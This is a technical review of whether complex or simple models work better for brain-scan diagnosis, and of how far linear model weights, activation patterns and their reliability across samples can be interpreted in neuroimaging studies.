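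On brain scans, complex models gained no advantage over linear ones at any sample size. When models sorted people into ten groups by age and sex, where guessing would be 10% accurate, the best kernel method reached 37.6% and the worst linear method 38.3%, using regional measurements from structural scans of 8,000 people. The results were similar for fluid intelligence, household income and household size. The linear models were also still improving with more data. Logistic regression gained about six percentage points between 100 and 1,000 people and another five between 1,000 and 8,000, so it had not yet reached its maximum accuracy.

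Schulz and colleagues tested whether noise could explain why kernel methods did no better than linear ones on brain scans. As they added random noise to images of handwritten digits, the gap between the two kinds of method narrowed and then disappeared, and the results came to resemble those for brain scans. In a separate simulation with two groups separated by a U-shaped boundary, noise blurred the groups until the best possible boundary was nearly straight. They offered this explanation only tentatively. If it is right, scanning more people wouldn't help a flexible model much, because noise would already have removed the curved boundary from the data, but better scans might help.

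Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that Schulz and colleagues had mostly given deep networks regional summaries or single slices, which limited their main strength, finding their own features in a whole image. Abrol and colleagues used a similar ten-group task with 12,314 people from UK Biobank and trained networks on complete three-dimensional maps of grey matter. With 10,000 training scans, the networks were 58.2% accurate, compared with 51.2% for the best standard method. When predicting age, the network had an average error of 2.94 years, compared with 3.25 for the best standard method.

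Schulz and colleagues tried one three-dimensional network, late in the review process, and found that it predicted age only as well as a linear model. Abrol and colleagues traced that result to a coding error. So the evidence that flexible models gain nothing from whole scans of 8,000 people is weaker than it looked in 2020.

The standard methods in the 2021 study were also at a disadvantage. They could not handle the full maps, so the team condensed the maps with general-purpose techniques, the best of which was a random projection that mixes voxels without regard to anatomy. The team did not give them the volumes of named regions. The standard methods did as well as the trained network when the team gave them the features it had learned. The network's advantage therefore came from its features, not its final decision rule. This fits Rudin's condition, since the simple models matched the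 network once they had a table of good features.

In the ten-group task, the neural networks had a statistically significant lead only when they were trained on more than 1,157 people, the size of the test set. A team with 80 patients is far below that number. Abrol and colleagues did report an advantage with fewer people. Using 428 training scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study, they predicted scores on a 30-point test of memory and thinking. The network's average error was 1.74 points, compared with 1.81 for the best standard method, a difference too small for a clinician to notice. The significance test also treated 20 random splits of the same people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

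### Comparisons on patients

Age and sex are convenient to predict in experiments because they are known for everyone. Diagnosis is harder. Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks for classification of Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed earlier studies and found that more than half may have had leakage. They then trained several kinds of convolutional network, keeping the test participants separate. None did better than a support vector machine that used voxel values, even though Alzheimer's ought to suit deep networks, since it visibly shrinks the brain and thousands of scans are available to researchers.

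The most thorough recent comparison is *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, September 2026). The simple model was a logistic regression on 178 measurements of brain regions, including their volume, surface area and cortical thickness, which a program called FreeSurfer extracts from a structural scan. The paper compares it with a convolutional network trained from scratch and two vision transformers, which cut the scan into small cubes and relate each cube to the others.

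The team pretrained both transformers as foundation models on 69,878 scans from 65,249 people, mostly from UK Biobank, with three-quarters of each scan blanked out. They also pretrained one of them to outline 39 brain regions, so that its internal features would reflect anatomy. This model appears in the table as the anatomy transformer.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Best model | Did it clearly beat the linear model? |
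|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, mild impairment or healthy | 1,453 people | 364 people, plus seven outside groups of 69 to 4,926 | Anatomy transformer, in seven of eight groups | Only in one outside group of 150 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 1,572 scans | 460 scans | Standard transformer | No |
| Brain tumour with or without an IDH gene mutation | 1,874 scans | 106 scans | Anatomy transformer | No |
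| Epilepsy or healthy | 82 people | 81 people | Standard transformer | No |

The epilepsy task is the closest to the imagined study. The team could not apply the convolutional network to it because 82 people were too few to train on. The data sets for Parkinson's and the tumour mutation were also small, so the team kept the pretrained transformers fixed and trained only a logistic regression on their output features. Those two tasks therefore compared two logistic regressions, one using 178 named measurements and the other using unnamed features from a network.

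Yu and colleagues suspected that the complex models had not outperformed simpler ones because there were too few labelled scans for each task. To test this, they trained the same models on 62,890 scans to estimate age. This time the transformers did best, and the linear model's errors were one to two years larger than theirs. The anatomy transformer's average error was 2.54 years on people from UK Biobank and 4.19 years on each of two outside groups. The convolutional network, trained from scratch on the same scans, did worse than the linear model, so complexity without pretraining was not enough even with this much data. The differences came mostly from people over 80, who were rare in the training data.

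The UK Biobank result probably makes the transformers look slightly better than they are. The four collections that supplied the scans for age training contain 69,878 scans in total, exactly the number used for pretraining. The 6,950 UK Biobank test scans must have been among them, so the transformers had already processed these scans, though without the ages. The transformers also did better on the two outside groups, which don't have this problem.

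Yu and colleagues' results don't show exactly where the crossover lies. The models performed almost equally well on Alzheimer's disease with about 1,500 people, and the transformers did much better on age with about 63,000 scans. The tasks also differ in how reliable their labels are, since a birth date is far more reliable than a psychiatric or neurological diagnosis. But neither this study nor Abrol and colleagues' provides good evidence that the crossover comes at a few dozen or a few hundred patients.

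### What a tie among 81 people can prove

A comparison on a small test set can find no significant difference between two models even when one is better. Suppose the epilepsy test set has about equal numbers of patients and controls, and a model's AUC on it is 0.80. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.10 either way. Two models tested on the same people share some of that error, because the same people tend to be hard for both to classify. If their errors are moderately correlated (0.5), the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is about 0.05. A transformer that was really better by 0.05, a worthwhile improvement, would then reach statistical significance only about one time in six.

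The tumour test set has 106 scans, but they may come from only about 27 people, since the full collection has 1,980 scans of 501 people, or about four each. The team kept each person's scans on one side of the split, but four scans of one tumour provide much less information than scans of four tumours.

Yu and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the people in the test set, which doesn't account for variation in who was in the training set. With only 82 people to train on, a different 82 could have produced a noticeably different model, so the error bars underestimate the uncertainty about which method is better.

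To show that two models are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 0.03 in AUC, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This usually takes thousands of test cases. One of the outside groups for Alzheimer's disease had 4,926 people, enough that a difference of 0.03 should have been detectable, so the lack of a significant gap there is much better evidence of near-equality than the epilepsy result.

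The transformers may also have a small real advantage. In the Alzheimer's task, the anatomy transformer beat the linear model in at least seven of the eight test groups. If the two models were equally good and the groups were independent, that would happen about 3.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the anatomy transformer was the best of four models and the eight groups all tested the same trained network. Still, the pattern is consistent with an advantage too small to detect in most of the groups.

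Yu and colleagues' results suggest that, with the amounts of labelled data that exist for these diseases, any advantage complex models have over models based on 178 anatomical measurements is too small to detect reliably. They do not show that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. A team with 80 patients could not detect such an advantage either, so if it chooses a black box for its accuracy, it will need evidence from someone else's larger study.

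### Thirty-two wins out of 35

*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) reports that deep learning outperformed standard machine learning in 32 of 35 direct comparisons on brain scans, which seems to contradict the evidence above. The count comes from *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2021), a review of studies published between 2013 and September 2019. The review includes none of the large comparisons already described.

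The tally counts a win whenever the deep network scored higher, whatever the margin. When Quaak and colleagues pooled the 16 studies that reported enough detail, deep learning had a log diagnostic odds ratio of 2.51, compared with 2.04 for standard methods. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.165), but it was among the four autism studies. Quaak and colleagues thought their analysis was too conservative because it ignored that each pair of models had used the same people, and they expected a paired analysis to favour deep learning.

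They also saw reasons to distrust deep learning's reported wins. Their search looked for papers about deep learning, and a team whose new network loses to an older method has little reason to publish. Teams probably also spent more effort tuning their own networks than the methods they compared them with. On a large shared collection of autism scans, one study reported 70% accuracy for a deep network and 65% for a support vector machine. Another team tuned a support vector machine properly on the same collection and got 72%. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but the 7-point gain from tuning was larger than the network's 5-point lead.

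Leakage probably produced some of the deep networks' largest advantages. The widest gap in the review's tables is 26 points, in an autism study where the deep network scored 93.6%. Quaak and colleagues noted that feature selection appeared to have used the whole data set, including the test participants. The second widest gap is 21 points, in a schizophrenia study that reported 99.3%. Quaak and colleagues suspected the same problem in that study.

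External validation, testing a finished model on people from another study, hospital or scanner, would have exposed much of this. Five of the 35 comparisons included a listed test on sites held out of training or on a second release of the data. For the other 30, only cross-validation or a single split of one collection is listed. Morgado says that external validation is rare in the field as a whole and warns against taking such results as evidence of clinical readiness. The 32 wins show that researchers who set out to demonstrate deep learning usually succeeded on their own data, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

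### Depression, and the cost of a short list

Winter and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, trained about four million models on several kinds of brain scan from 1,801 people, about half of whom had depression. The average accuracies ranged from 48% to 62%. The highest is close to the 61% that Flint and colleagues had found using structural scans from a similar number of people. Since average accuracy did not exceed 62% despite the millions of models tried, the choice of model is probably not the main obstacle. The scans may hold little information about the diagnosis, or the diagnosis may cover several different illnesses.

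In *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders* (2025), Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues compared 360 ways of building a depression classifier from functional connectivity. They varied the brain map, the measure of connectivity, the correction for differences between scanners and the type of model. They trained each classifier on data from 713 people at four sites and tested it on 449 people from four others. For most of the classifiers, they then swapped the two sets and repeated the process. Because they balanced the numbers of patients and controls, each individual model trained on only about 250 people from the first set. They left out deep learning because its performance depends so much on sample size.

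Of the five types of model, ridge and the support vector machine, both linear models that used all the connections, did best on average. The two sparse methods, which keep only a few connections, did worse. The random forest also did worse on average, but four of the ten best pipelines used it, so a nonlinear model could compete when combined with the right earlier steps. On the second set of sites, the ten best pipelines had an average accuracy of 68% and an average AUC of 0.74. Takahara and colleagues had chosen those ten partly for doing well on the same people, so both figures would probably be slightly lower for new patients.

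The choice of brain map and of connectivity measure affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Takahara and colleagues cautioned that the differences between pipelines were small and that their sample was not large enough to dismiss any method.

Takahara and colleagues' results suggest that more readable models can be somewhat less accurate, but the difference appeared between two kinds of linear model, sparse and dense. A sparse model gives a short list of connections that a clinician could check or a drug developer could target. The best pipeline gave a weight to each of the 71,631 connections among 379 brain regions. The researchers took the success of the dense models as a sign that the connections relevant to depression are spread throughout the brain. If so, any short list will leave some of them out.

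## Does a simple linear model explain itself?

Anyone with Takahara and colleagues' best depression classifier can look up its weight for every connection. Researchers often draw a linear model's weights on a picture of the brain and assume that the largest weights mark the regions the illness affects most. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call this a widespread misconception. A linear model can have a large weight for a region with no link to the illness and a weight near zero for a region the illness affects.

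### Two regions and head size

Suppose a team measures the volume of two brain regions in equal numbers of patients and controls. The illness enlarges region 1 and leaves region 2 alone, and people with bigger heads have more volume in both. In suitable units, with the average subtracted,

x₁ = s + h

x₂ = h

where s is the illness signal, +1 for a patient and −1 for a control. Head size, h, has a variance of 1 and nothing to do with the diagnosis. The illness signal also has a variance of 1, because the groups are equal.

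If head sizes follow a bell curve, a classifier that uses only region 1 is 84% accurate. It misses patients whose heads are more than one standard deviation smaller than average and wrongly flags controls with unusually large heads. Region 2 alone is no better than guessing. Subtracting region 2 from region 1 removes head size and leaves only s, which classifies everybody correctly, so the best linear model has a weight of 1 on region 1 and −1 on region 2.

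This model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone can do the subtraction, but its weight map is misleading. The two weights are the same size, so a reader would conclude that the illness enlarges region 1 and shrinks region 2 by the same amount. Region 2 is actually a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the illness that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites work on suppressors from 1941. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give the example of a model that might detect epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also need a reading of the background noise from a healthy region.

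Dropping region 2 would cut the accuracy from 100% to 84%, so its weight is not a training error and more data would not remove it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses a similar pair of features and reports that the best possible classifier must give the suppressor some weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Whitening, which removes the correlation between the features, did not remove the suppressor's influence.

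Head size is easy to measure, so a team can correct for it before training. Other shared influences are harder to remove. Haufe and colleagues mention the heartbeat, and *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) notes that neighbouring fMRI voxels have highly correlated noise.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than an informative channel. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two groups differ on one channel (a voxel or an electrode, say) but not on a second, and the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The correlation with group membership is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

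### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction in which a model runs. A forward model describes how the measurements arise from the signal:

x = As + noise

Here x is the list of a person's features and A holds one number per feature, the strength with which the signal appears in it. In the two-region example, A is (1, 0) and head size is part of the noise. A linear classifier is a backward model. It starts from the measurements and estimates the signal as a weighted sum:

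ŝ = w·x

A linear model's weights have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show how much of it serves each purpose.

Haufe and colleagues' transform converts the weights of a backward model into the matching forward model. It treats the model's output ŝ as the signal and works out how much each feature changes, on average, when the output rises by one. Write

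x = aŝ + e

where e is everything in the features that is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ eliminates e and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a × Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. So

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

The list a is the activation pattern. In the two-region example, region 1 has a variance of 2 (illness plus head size), region 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, from the head size they share. With weights of 1 and −1:

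- region 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- region 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output equals s, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). This matches the forward model, and region 2 now has a value of zero.

Haufe and colleagues tested the transform on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, an unrelated distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They trained logistic regression on 100 such data sets and compared the resulting maps with the true one. The weight maps correlated with the true map at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the lasso and 0.76 with ridge, while the activation patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. Every type of weight map also had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid that contained the distractor but no signal. Those weights were so stable across data sets that they would have been significant in a statistical test, so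 testing weights for significance does not rule out suppressors.

Each simulated data set had 1,000 measurements of 64 features, which is far more measurements per feature than 80 people and 4,005 connections provide. Also, if a classifier's output is mostly noise, the transform will highlight the features that carry the noise. Haufe and colleagues suggest using an unbiased estimate of accuracy to judge whether a pattern is worth interpreting. This seriously limits the method for depression classifiers, whose accuracy in large samples is modest.

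### What the classifier adds to a group comparison

Linear discriminant analysis is a classic way to train a linear classifier. It is the best possible method when both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average features of patients and controls, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ, as the transform does, cancels the inverse:

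a ∝ ΣΣ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) = m₁ − m₀

The activation pattern is proportional to the difference between the two groups' averages. The team could have made the same map without a classifier, by averaging each region in patients and in controls and subtracting one average from the other.

Σ has no inverse when features outnumber people, so plain discriminant analysis fails on the imagined study of 80 people. But infinitely many other linear models fit all 80 labels exactly. Each model's output equals the label (+1 or −1), so the pattern, calculated on the same 80 people, is always half the difference between the group averages. The transform therefore turns all their weight maps into the same map, which is again the ordinary group comparison.

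Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for discriminant analysis and least-squares regression, the classifier improves prediction but gives no more insight than analyzing one feature at a time. In their simulation, the covariance between each sensor and the label recovered the true map about as well as the transformed patterns did.

The classifier adds a prediction for each person and a test on people it was not trained on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that combining features also makes it easier to detect any information about the groups in the scans, because a classifier can allow for noise that the features share. In the two-region example, the group comparison correctly singles out region 1, but only a classifier that also uses region 2 classifies everyone correctly.

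For penalised models, the pattern can differ from the group difference, and the group difference may then be the better map of the illness. Suppose the team trains a ridge model on the two regions, with the penalty λ set to 1 and the squared error averaged over people. The weights come out as 0.4 and −0.2. The penalty keeps the model from cancelling head size completely, so its output is 0.4s + 0.2h. Region 2 varies with that output, and the transform gives it a third of region 1's value. This fraction approaches a half as the penalty grows. The difference between the group averages is zero for region 2 whatever the penalty. Haufe and colleagues describe this effect as a smoothing of the group difference by the covariance of the data.

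An activation pattern therefore shows what varies with the model's output. It maps the illness only to the extent that the output tracks the illness and nothing else, which is least likely in small studies because they need strong penalties.

### Near-identical regions

Weights also mislead because many brain features are nearly copies of each other, such as the same structure on the left and right sides. If two practically identical regions both carry the illness signal, any two weights that add up to 1 give practically the same output and accuracy, so only the penalty determines which weights the model uses.

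| Weights | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) | Lasso penalty (sum of sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 13 | 5 |

The ridge penalty is smallest when the two regions share the weight equally. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) state in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* that each of k identical features gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. This distorts a weight map. If ten voxels carry the same strong signal and any one of them alone would get a weight of 1, each gets 0.1. A single voxel elsewhere with a weight of 0.2 then looks twice as important as any of the ten, although its signal is much weaker.

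The lasso penalty is the same for every way of splitting a positive weight between two identical regions, so it favours none of them. Real regions are never identical, so one will fit the labels slightly better in the study's 80 participants and enter the model first. Adding the other region then improves the fit too little to offset its penalty. Friedman and colleagues say that the lasso tends to pick one of several highly correlated features and ignore the rest. Its choice may rest on measurement noise, so it could easily select the other region in a different sample of 80 people.

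The lasso also cannot select more features than there are people in the training sample. When Friedman and colleagues applied it to data on 3,571 genes from 72 patients with leukaemia, it could keep at most 72 genes. Similarly, a lasso model trained on 80 people can keep at most 80 of 4,005 connections, even if the illness affects a thousand. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, tends to select correlated features together.

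The transform partly repairs the lasso's omissions. If two regions are nearly identical and the model gives them weights of 1 and 0, the output is just the first region. The second varies with it almost perfectly, so both get a value close to 1 in the pattern. But the pattern is no longer the short list that made the lasso attractive. Haufe and colleagues stress that sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern, and that penalties on the weights do not make them easier to interpret. A clinician with a list of ten connections knows which measurements the classifier needs, which is useful for checking or running it, but the list does not show that the illness is confined to those ten connections.

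### How often the weights mislead in practice

The examples so far were built to show the problem, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) doubted that it is common. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, they pointed out that the signal in Haufe and colleagues' examples was weak relative to the noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used recordings from electrodes implanted in the head of one patient with epilepsy, who was resting with closed eyes, and kept 38 channels of good quality. They divided the recording into trials, randomly labelled each trial A or B, and added an artificial signal to some of the channels in the A trials, so the noise was real and they knew exactly where the signal was.

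They then varied the strength of the signal and the number of channels that had it, and trained two linear models, a support vector machine and multiple kernel learning, to tell A from B. Multiple kernel learning groups each channel's time points and keeps only some of the groups. Both models gave substantial weight to some channels without a signal, but only when the signal was weak. In most cases, such channels were unlikely to rank among the ten with the largest weights, and multiple kernel learning had fewer of them than the support vector machine. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong, so a group comparison is not a perfect standard either.

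The result is reassuring for strong, widespread signals, though chance explains part of it. If 30 of the 38 channels have the signal, ten channels picked at random will include only about two without it. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2% to 20% of the channels respond to a given condition. That is at most eight of the 38, so any list of ten channels must include at least two without a signal.

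Psychiatric classifiers probably rely on weak signals, and the false positives occurred when signals were weak. The data also came from a single brain, while a clinical classifier compares people, whose brains differ in size, age and many other factors that affect multiple regions. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the real difference between conditions, but that it is hard to know whether they do in a given data set. They suggest comparing several analyses, including tests of one feature at a time and both sparse and dense models.

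### Choosing a model for its map

A team could choose a model whose weights are already close to the true map, instead of transforming the weights after training. Kia and colleagues (2017) proposed an interpretability score for this in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*. They train the model many times on resampled data and average the cosine of the angle between each weight map and the true map. The cosine is 1 when the two maps point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Kia and colleagues proved that the score equals the product of two measures, how well the resampled maps agree with one another and how close their average is to the true map.

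The true map is unknown for real data, so Kia and colleagues used the difference between the average recordings in the two conditions instead. They then chose the strength of the lasso penalty by averaging the resulting approximate measure of interpretability with accuracy, excluding models below 60% accuracy.

They tried this on magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Sixteen people had looked at pictures of faces and scrambled faces, and the team trained a separate classifier for each person on 76,500 features. When they chose the penalty to maximize accuracy alone, the average accuracy was 83% and the interpretability 0.31. When they used the combined score instead, accuracy fell to 79% and interpretability doubled to 0.62. On Haufe and colleagues' example in which the suppressor has twice the weight, the lasso was 98.8% accurate with both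 channels and 92.9% when the penalty was strong enough to drop the suppressor.

This is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability within a single family of linear models, but it arises only if the weights themselves must resemble the true map. A team that transforms the weights instead can keep the more accurate classifier and still get a map. Kia and colleagues object that the transform uses the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from small samples. Their own substitute for the true map doesn't avoid this difficulty, because they also prove that it is proportional to the activation pattern of a least-squares classifier. In effect, weights score higher the more they resemble an ordinary comparison of averages, which the team has already calculated. The score may still be useful to a team that wants a single set of numbers for both prediction and display. The transform does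 not guarantee that maps from classifiers trained on different people will agree.

### Reading weights and patterns together

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, separate two properties of a feature. One is whether it varies with the condition when considered alone. An activation pattern is a guide to this if the model's output tracks the condition well, and a group comparison tests it directly. The other is whether the feature improves the prediction when the model already has all the others. Weights are a rough guide to this, and a better test is to shuffle one feature's values between people and see whether accuracy falls. Researchers who check both can sort regions into four kinds:

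| Varies with the illness alone | Improves prediction given the others | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Linked to the illness, but possibly only indirectly |
| Yes | No | Linked to the illness only through other measured regions |
| No | Yes | A suppressor |
| No | No | Of no use to the classifier |

Weichwald and colleagues regard suppressors as informative because a suppressor shows that two features share an influence unrelated to the condition.

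The sorting assumes that the team can establish each yes and no, but a sample of 80 people is rarely large enough for that. It can also fail when two regions have nearly identical measurements. Even if the illness acts directly on one of them, each region adds almost nothing once the model has the other, so both can end up in the second row.

Both methods miss some links to an illness. Suppose that in patients one of two brain regions is large and the other small, in either order, while in controls both are large or both are small. If each region has the same average size in both groups, the activation pattern is zero and a linear model gives neither region any weight. *cc-Shapley* describes such features, which matter only in combination.

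Weights and patterns also cannot establish cause in a clinical classifier. Weichwald and colleagues found that a single model, interpreted on its own, supports a clear causal conclusion only if it is a forward model of an experiment in which researchers control the condition, such as which picture a volunteer sees. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have depression. If a region is smaller in patients, the illness may have shrunk it, a small region may have made the illness more likely, or something else, such as medication, may have changed the region in people already ill. All three could produce the same weights and pattern.

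Haufe and colleagues use the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut. A surgeon who relied on a weight map could remove healthy tissue because it was a good suppressor, and leave the diseased tissue in place. An activation pattern would at least show the surgeon where the signal appears. But some of those regions may only receive the signal from elsewhere, and removing them would not stop it at its source.

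## Does the same pattern come back in new people, and does that conflict with accuracy?

Pattern reliability is how closely the feature importances agree when a team trains the same kind of model again on different people. Suppose the imagined team transforms its classifier's weights, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, and finds that the activation pattern is strongest in the connections between the thalamus and the motor cortex. Before anyone builds a theory or a treatment on those connections, the team should check whether training on another 80 people would highlight the same ones.

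Some researchers have found that choices that increase a model's accuracy also make its pattern less reliable. If this were always true, a team would have to choose between accuracy and understanding even among linear models.

### Measuring the agreement

Researchers usually measure reliability by split-half training. They divide their participants into two halves, train the same kind of model separately on each, and get two lists of feature importances, f₁ and f₂. Then they calculate the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For each feature, they work out how far its importance lies from the overall average in each half and multiply the two distances. They average these products over all the features and divide by the variance of the importances:

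ICC = Σ (f₁ₖ − m)(f₂ₖ − m) / (K × s²)

K is the number of features, the sum runs over all of them, and m and s² are the mean and variance of both lists pooled. Identical patterns give an ICC of 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give a negative value.

With four connections, the importances might be 3, 1, −1 and −3 in one half and 1, 3, −3 and −1 in the other. Each half has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, and the product of each connection's two importances is 3, so the ICC is 12 / (4 × 5) = 0.6. Every connection has the same sign in both halves, but the two with the largest importances in one half, ignoring sign, have the smallest in the other.

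The halves must contain different people. Many papers instead check whether the same features come up in every round of cross-validation, but those rounds share most of their training data. With 200 people and ten rounds, any two models share 160 of their 180 training people. *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity* (Tian and Zalesky, 2021) compared the two methods on the same data. The ICC between cross-validation rounds was above 0.98, but for cognitive scores, agreement between separate groups of people was poor.

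### Evidence for a conflict

The idea of a conflict goes back at least to 2012, when Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues published *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*. They trained three kinds of linear classifier on functional scans, varied the type and strength of the penalty on the weights, and found a trade-off between accuracy and the reproducibility of the brain maps. Tuning the penalty for accuracy alone could also leave out known parts of the brain network involved in the experiment.

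Tian and Zalesky looked at how finely researchers divide the brain. They used about an hour of fMRI per person from healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-mapping study. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into two groups of 200, trained linear models on each group and repeated this 100 times. The models predicted three cognitive scores and, for comparison, the person's sex from 70,500 connections. These are the average results for ridge regression, with accuracy given as the correlation between predicted and actual values:

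| Outcome | Accuracy | Reliability of raw weights | Reliability of transformed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (puzzles) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Crystallised intelligence (vocabulary) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Reliability was low because the weights depended on which people were in the training sample. Randomness in the training was not the cause, since retraining on the same people gave almost identical weights. In one typical split, the pattern for fluid intelligence emphasised the temporal cortex in one half of the sample and the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other, so a researcher with only one half could have confidently reported different regions depending on which half it was.

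The lasso produces the short lists of connections that are easiest to read, but it was the least reliable of the penalised models. Its raw weights had a reliability between 0.01 and 0.04 for the cognitive scores, so the list from one group of 200 people barely predicted the list from the other. Its accuracy was only slightly below ridge regression's.

Tian and Zalesky then repeated the ridge analysis with maps that divided the brain into 15 to 300 networks. Going from 300 networks to 15 raised the reliability of the weights for cognitive scores from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but lost between 9% and 45% of the accuracy. A plausible reason is that averaging over large areas cancels noise and merges near-duplicate connections, but blurs details that help prediction. Other factors also mattered, because a map of 376 regions built in a different way gave more reliable weights than the 300-network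 map.

### More people and more outcomes

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, doubted that accuracy and reliability generally conflict. If the link between brain and behaviour is similar in two groups of people, a model trained on one group should predict well in the other, and models trained on each should be similar. Accuracy and reliability should then rise together.

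They tested this on 5,260 unrelated children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which scans children at 21 sites in the United States. From 87,571 connections per child, they predicted 36 measures: 16 of cognition, 11 of mental health and 9 of impulsive personality. They combined the sites into ten clusters and put five clusters in each half, so the halves never shared a site. There are 126 ways to do this, and they used them all. The averages for the cognitive measures, with about 2,600 children in each half, were:

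| Model | Accuracy | Reliability of raw weights | Reliability of transformed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | (has no weights) | 0.76 |

Kernel ridge regression is equivalent to a linear model here, so it has a weight for every connection. Its transformed weights had a reliability of 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The raw weights of all three linear models were unreliable for every kind of measure, even with thousands of children, and Chen and colleagues advise against interpreting them.

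They also repeated the analysis with samples of 200, 400, 1,000 and 1,500 children, and reliability grew with sample size. The transformed weights from kernel ridge were more reliable at 200 than the raw weights were at 2,600, but their reliability was still below 0.4 at 400, in line with Tian and Zalesky's results. At 1,000, the transformed weights for cognition were more reliable than testing one connection at a time was with 2,600 children (0.58). Even the smallest of these samples is more than twice the size of the imagined study.

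Across the 36 measures, the ones that kernel ridge predicted more accurately also had more reliable patterns. The correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.78 for transformed weights and 0.97 for raw weights. Tian and Zalesky's table has the same tendency, and sex has by far the highest accuracy and reliability in it. But accuracy and reliability had no clear relationship across the four models. Ridge regression was the most accurate for cognition but had less reliable patterns than kernel ridge, and the lasso had the least reliable patterns but was not the least accurate.

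Whether accuracy and reliability conflict depends on what a team changes. Refining the brain map or tuning the penalty may raise accuracy but lower reliability, while studying an outcome with a stronger link to the brain or recruiting more people tends to improve both.

### A pattern can be reliable and wrong

Chen and colleagues also proved that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for correct importances. The proof works like the split of prediction error into bias and variance. Let g be the true importances, f the importances estimated from one sample, and f̄ the average of f over all possible samples of that size. Then

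average of |g − f|² = |g − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²

where |…|² means the sum of the squared differences over all features. The expansion also produces a term that multiplies (g − f̄) by (f − f̄), but it averages to zero because f is, by definition, as often above its own average as below it, weighted by distance.

The last term is the variance, which is large when patterns change from sample to sample. A large variance makes the total error large, so a pattern cannot be accurate without being reliable. But a reliable pattern can still have a large bias, |g − f̄|². Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a penalty so strong that it drives every weight to zero, which produces the same useless pattern in every sample. Suppressors are a more realistic example, because they can get large weights in sample after sample.

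Methods that artificially steady the weights therefore need care. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes a network that enlarges a small training set by generating connection data for artificial people. The paper reports steadier weights than a rival generator produced, but repeats the warning that low variance is not sufficient. It also compared the weights across rounds of cross-validation, which overstates their stability.

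For linear models, Chen and colleagues connect the errors in the weights to the errors in prediction. If Δ is the list of differences between the true and estimated weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, then

prediction error = noise + average of ΔᵀΣΔ

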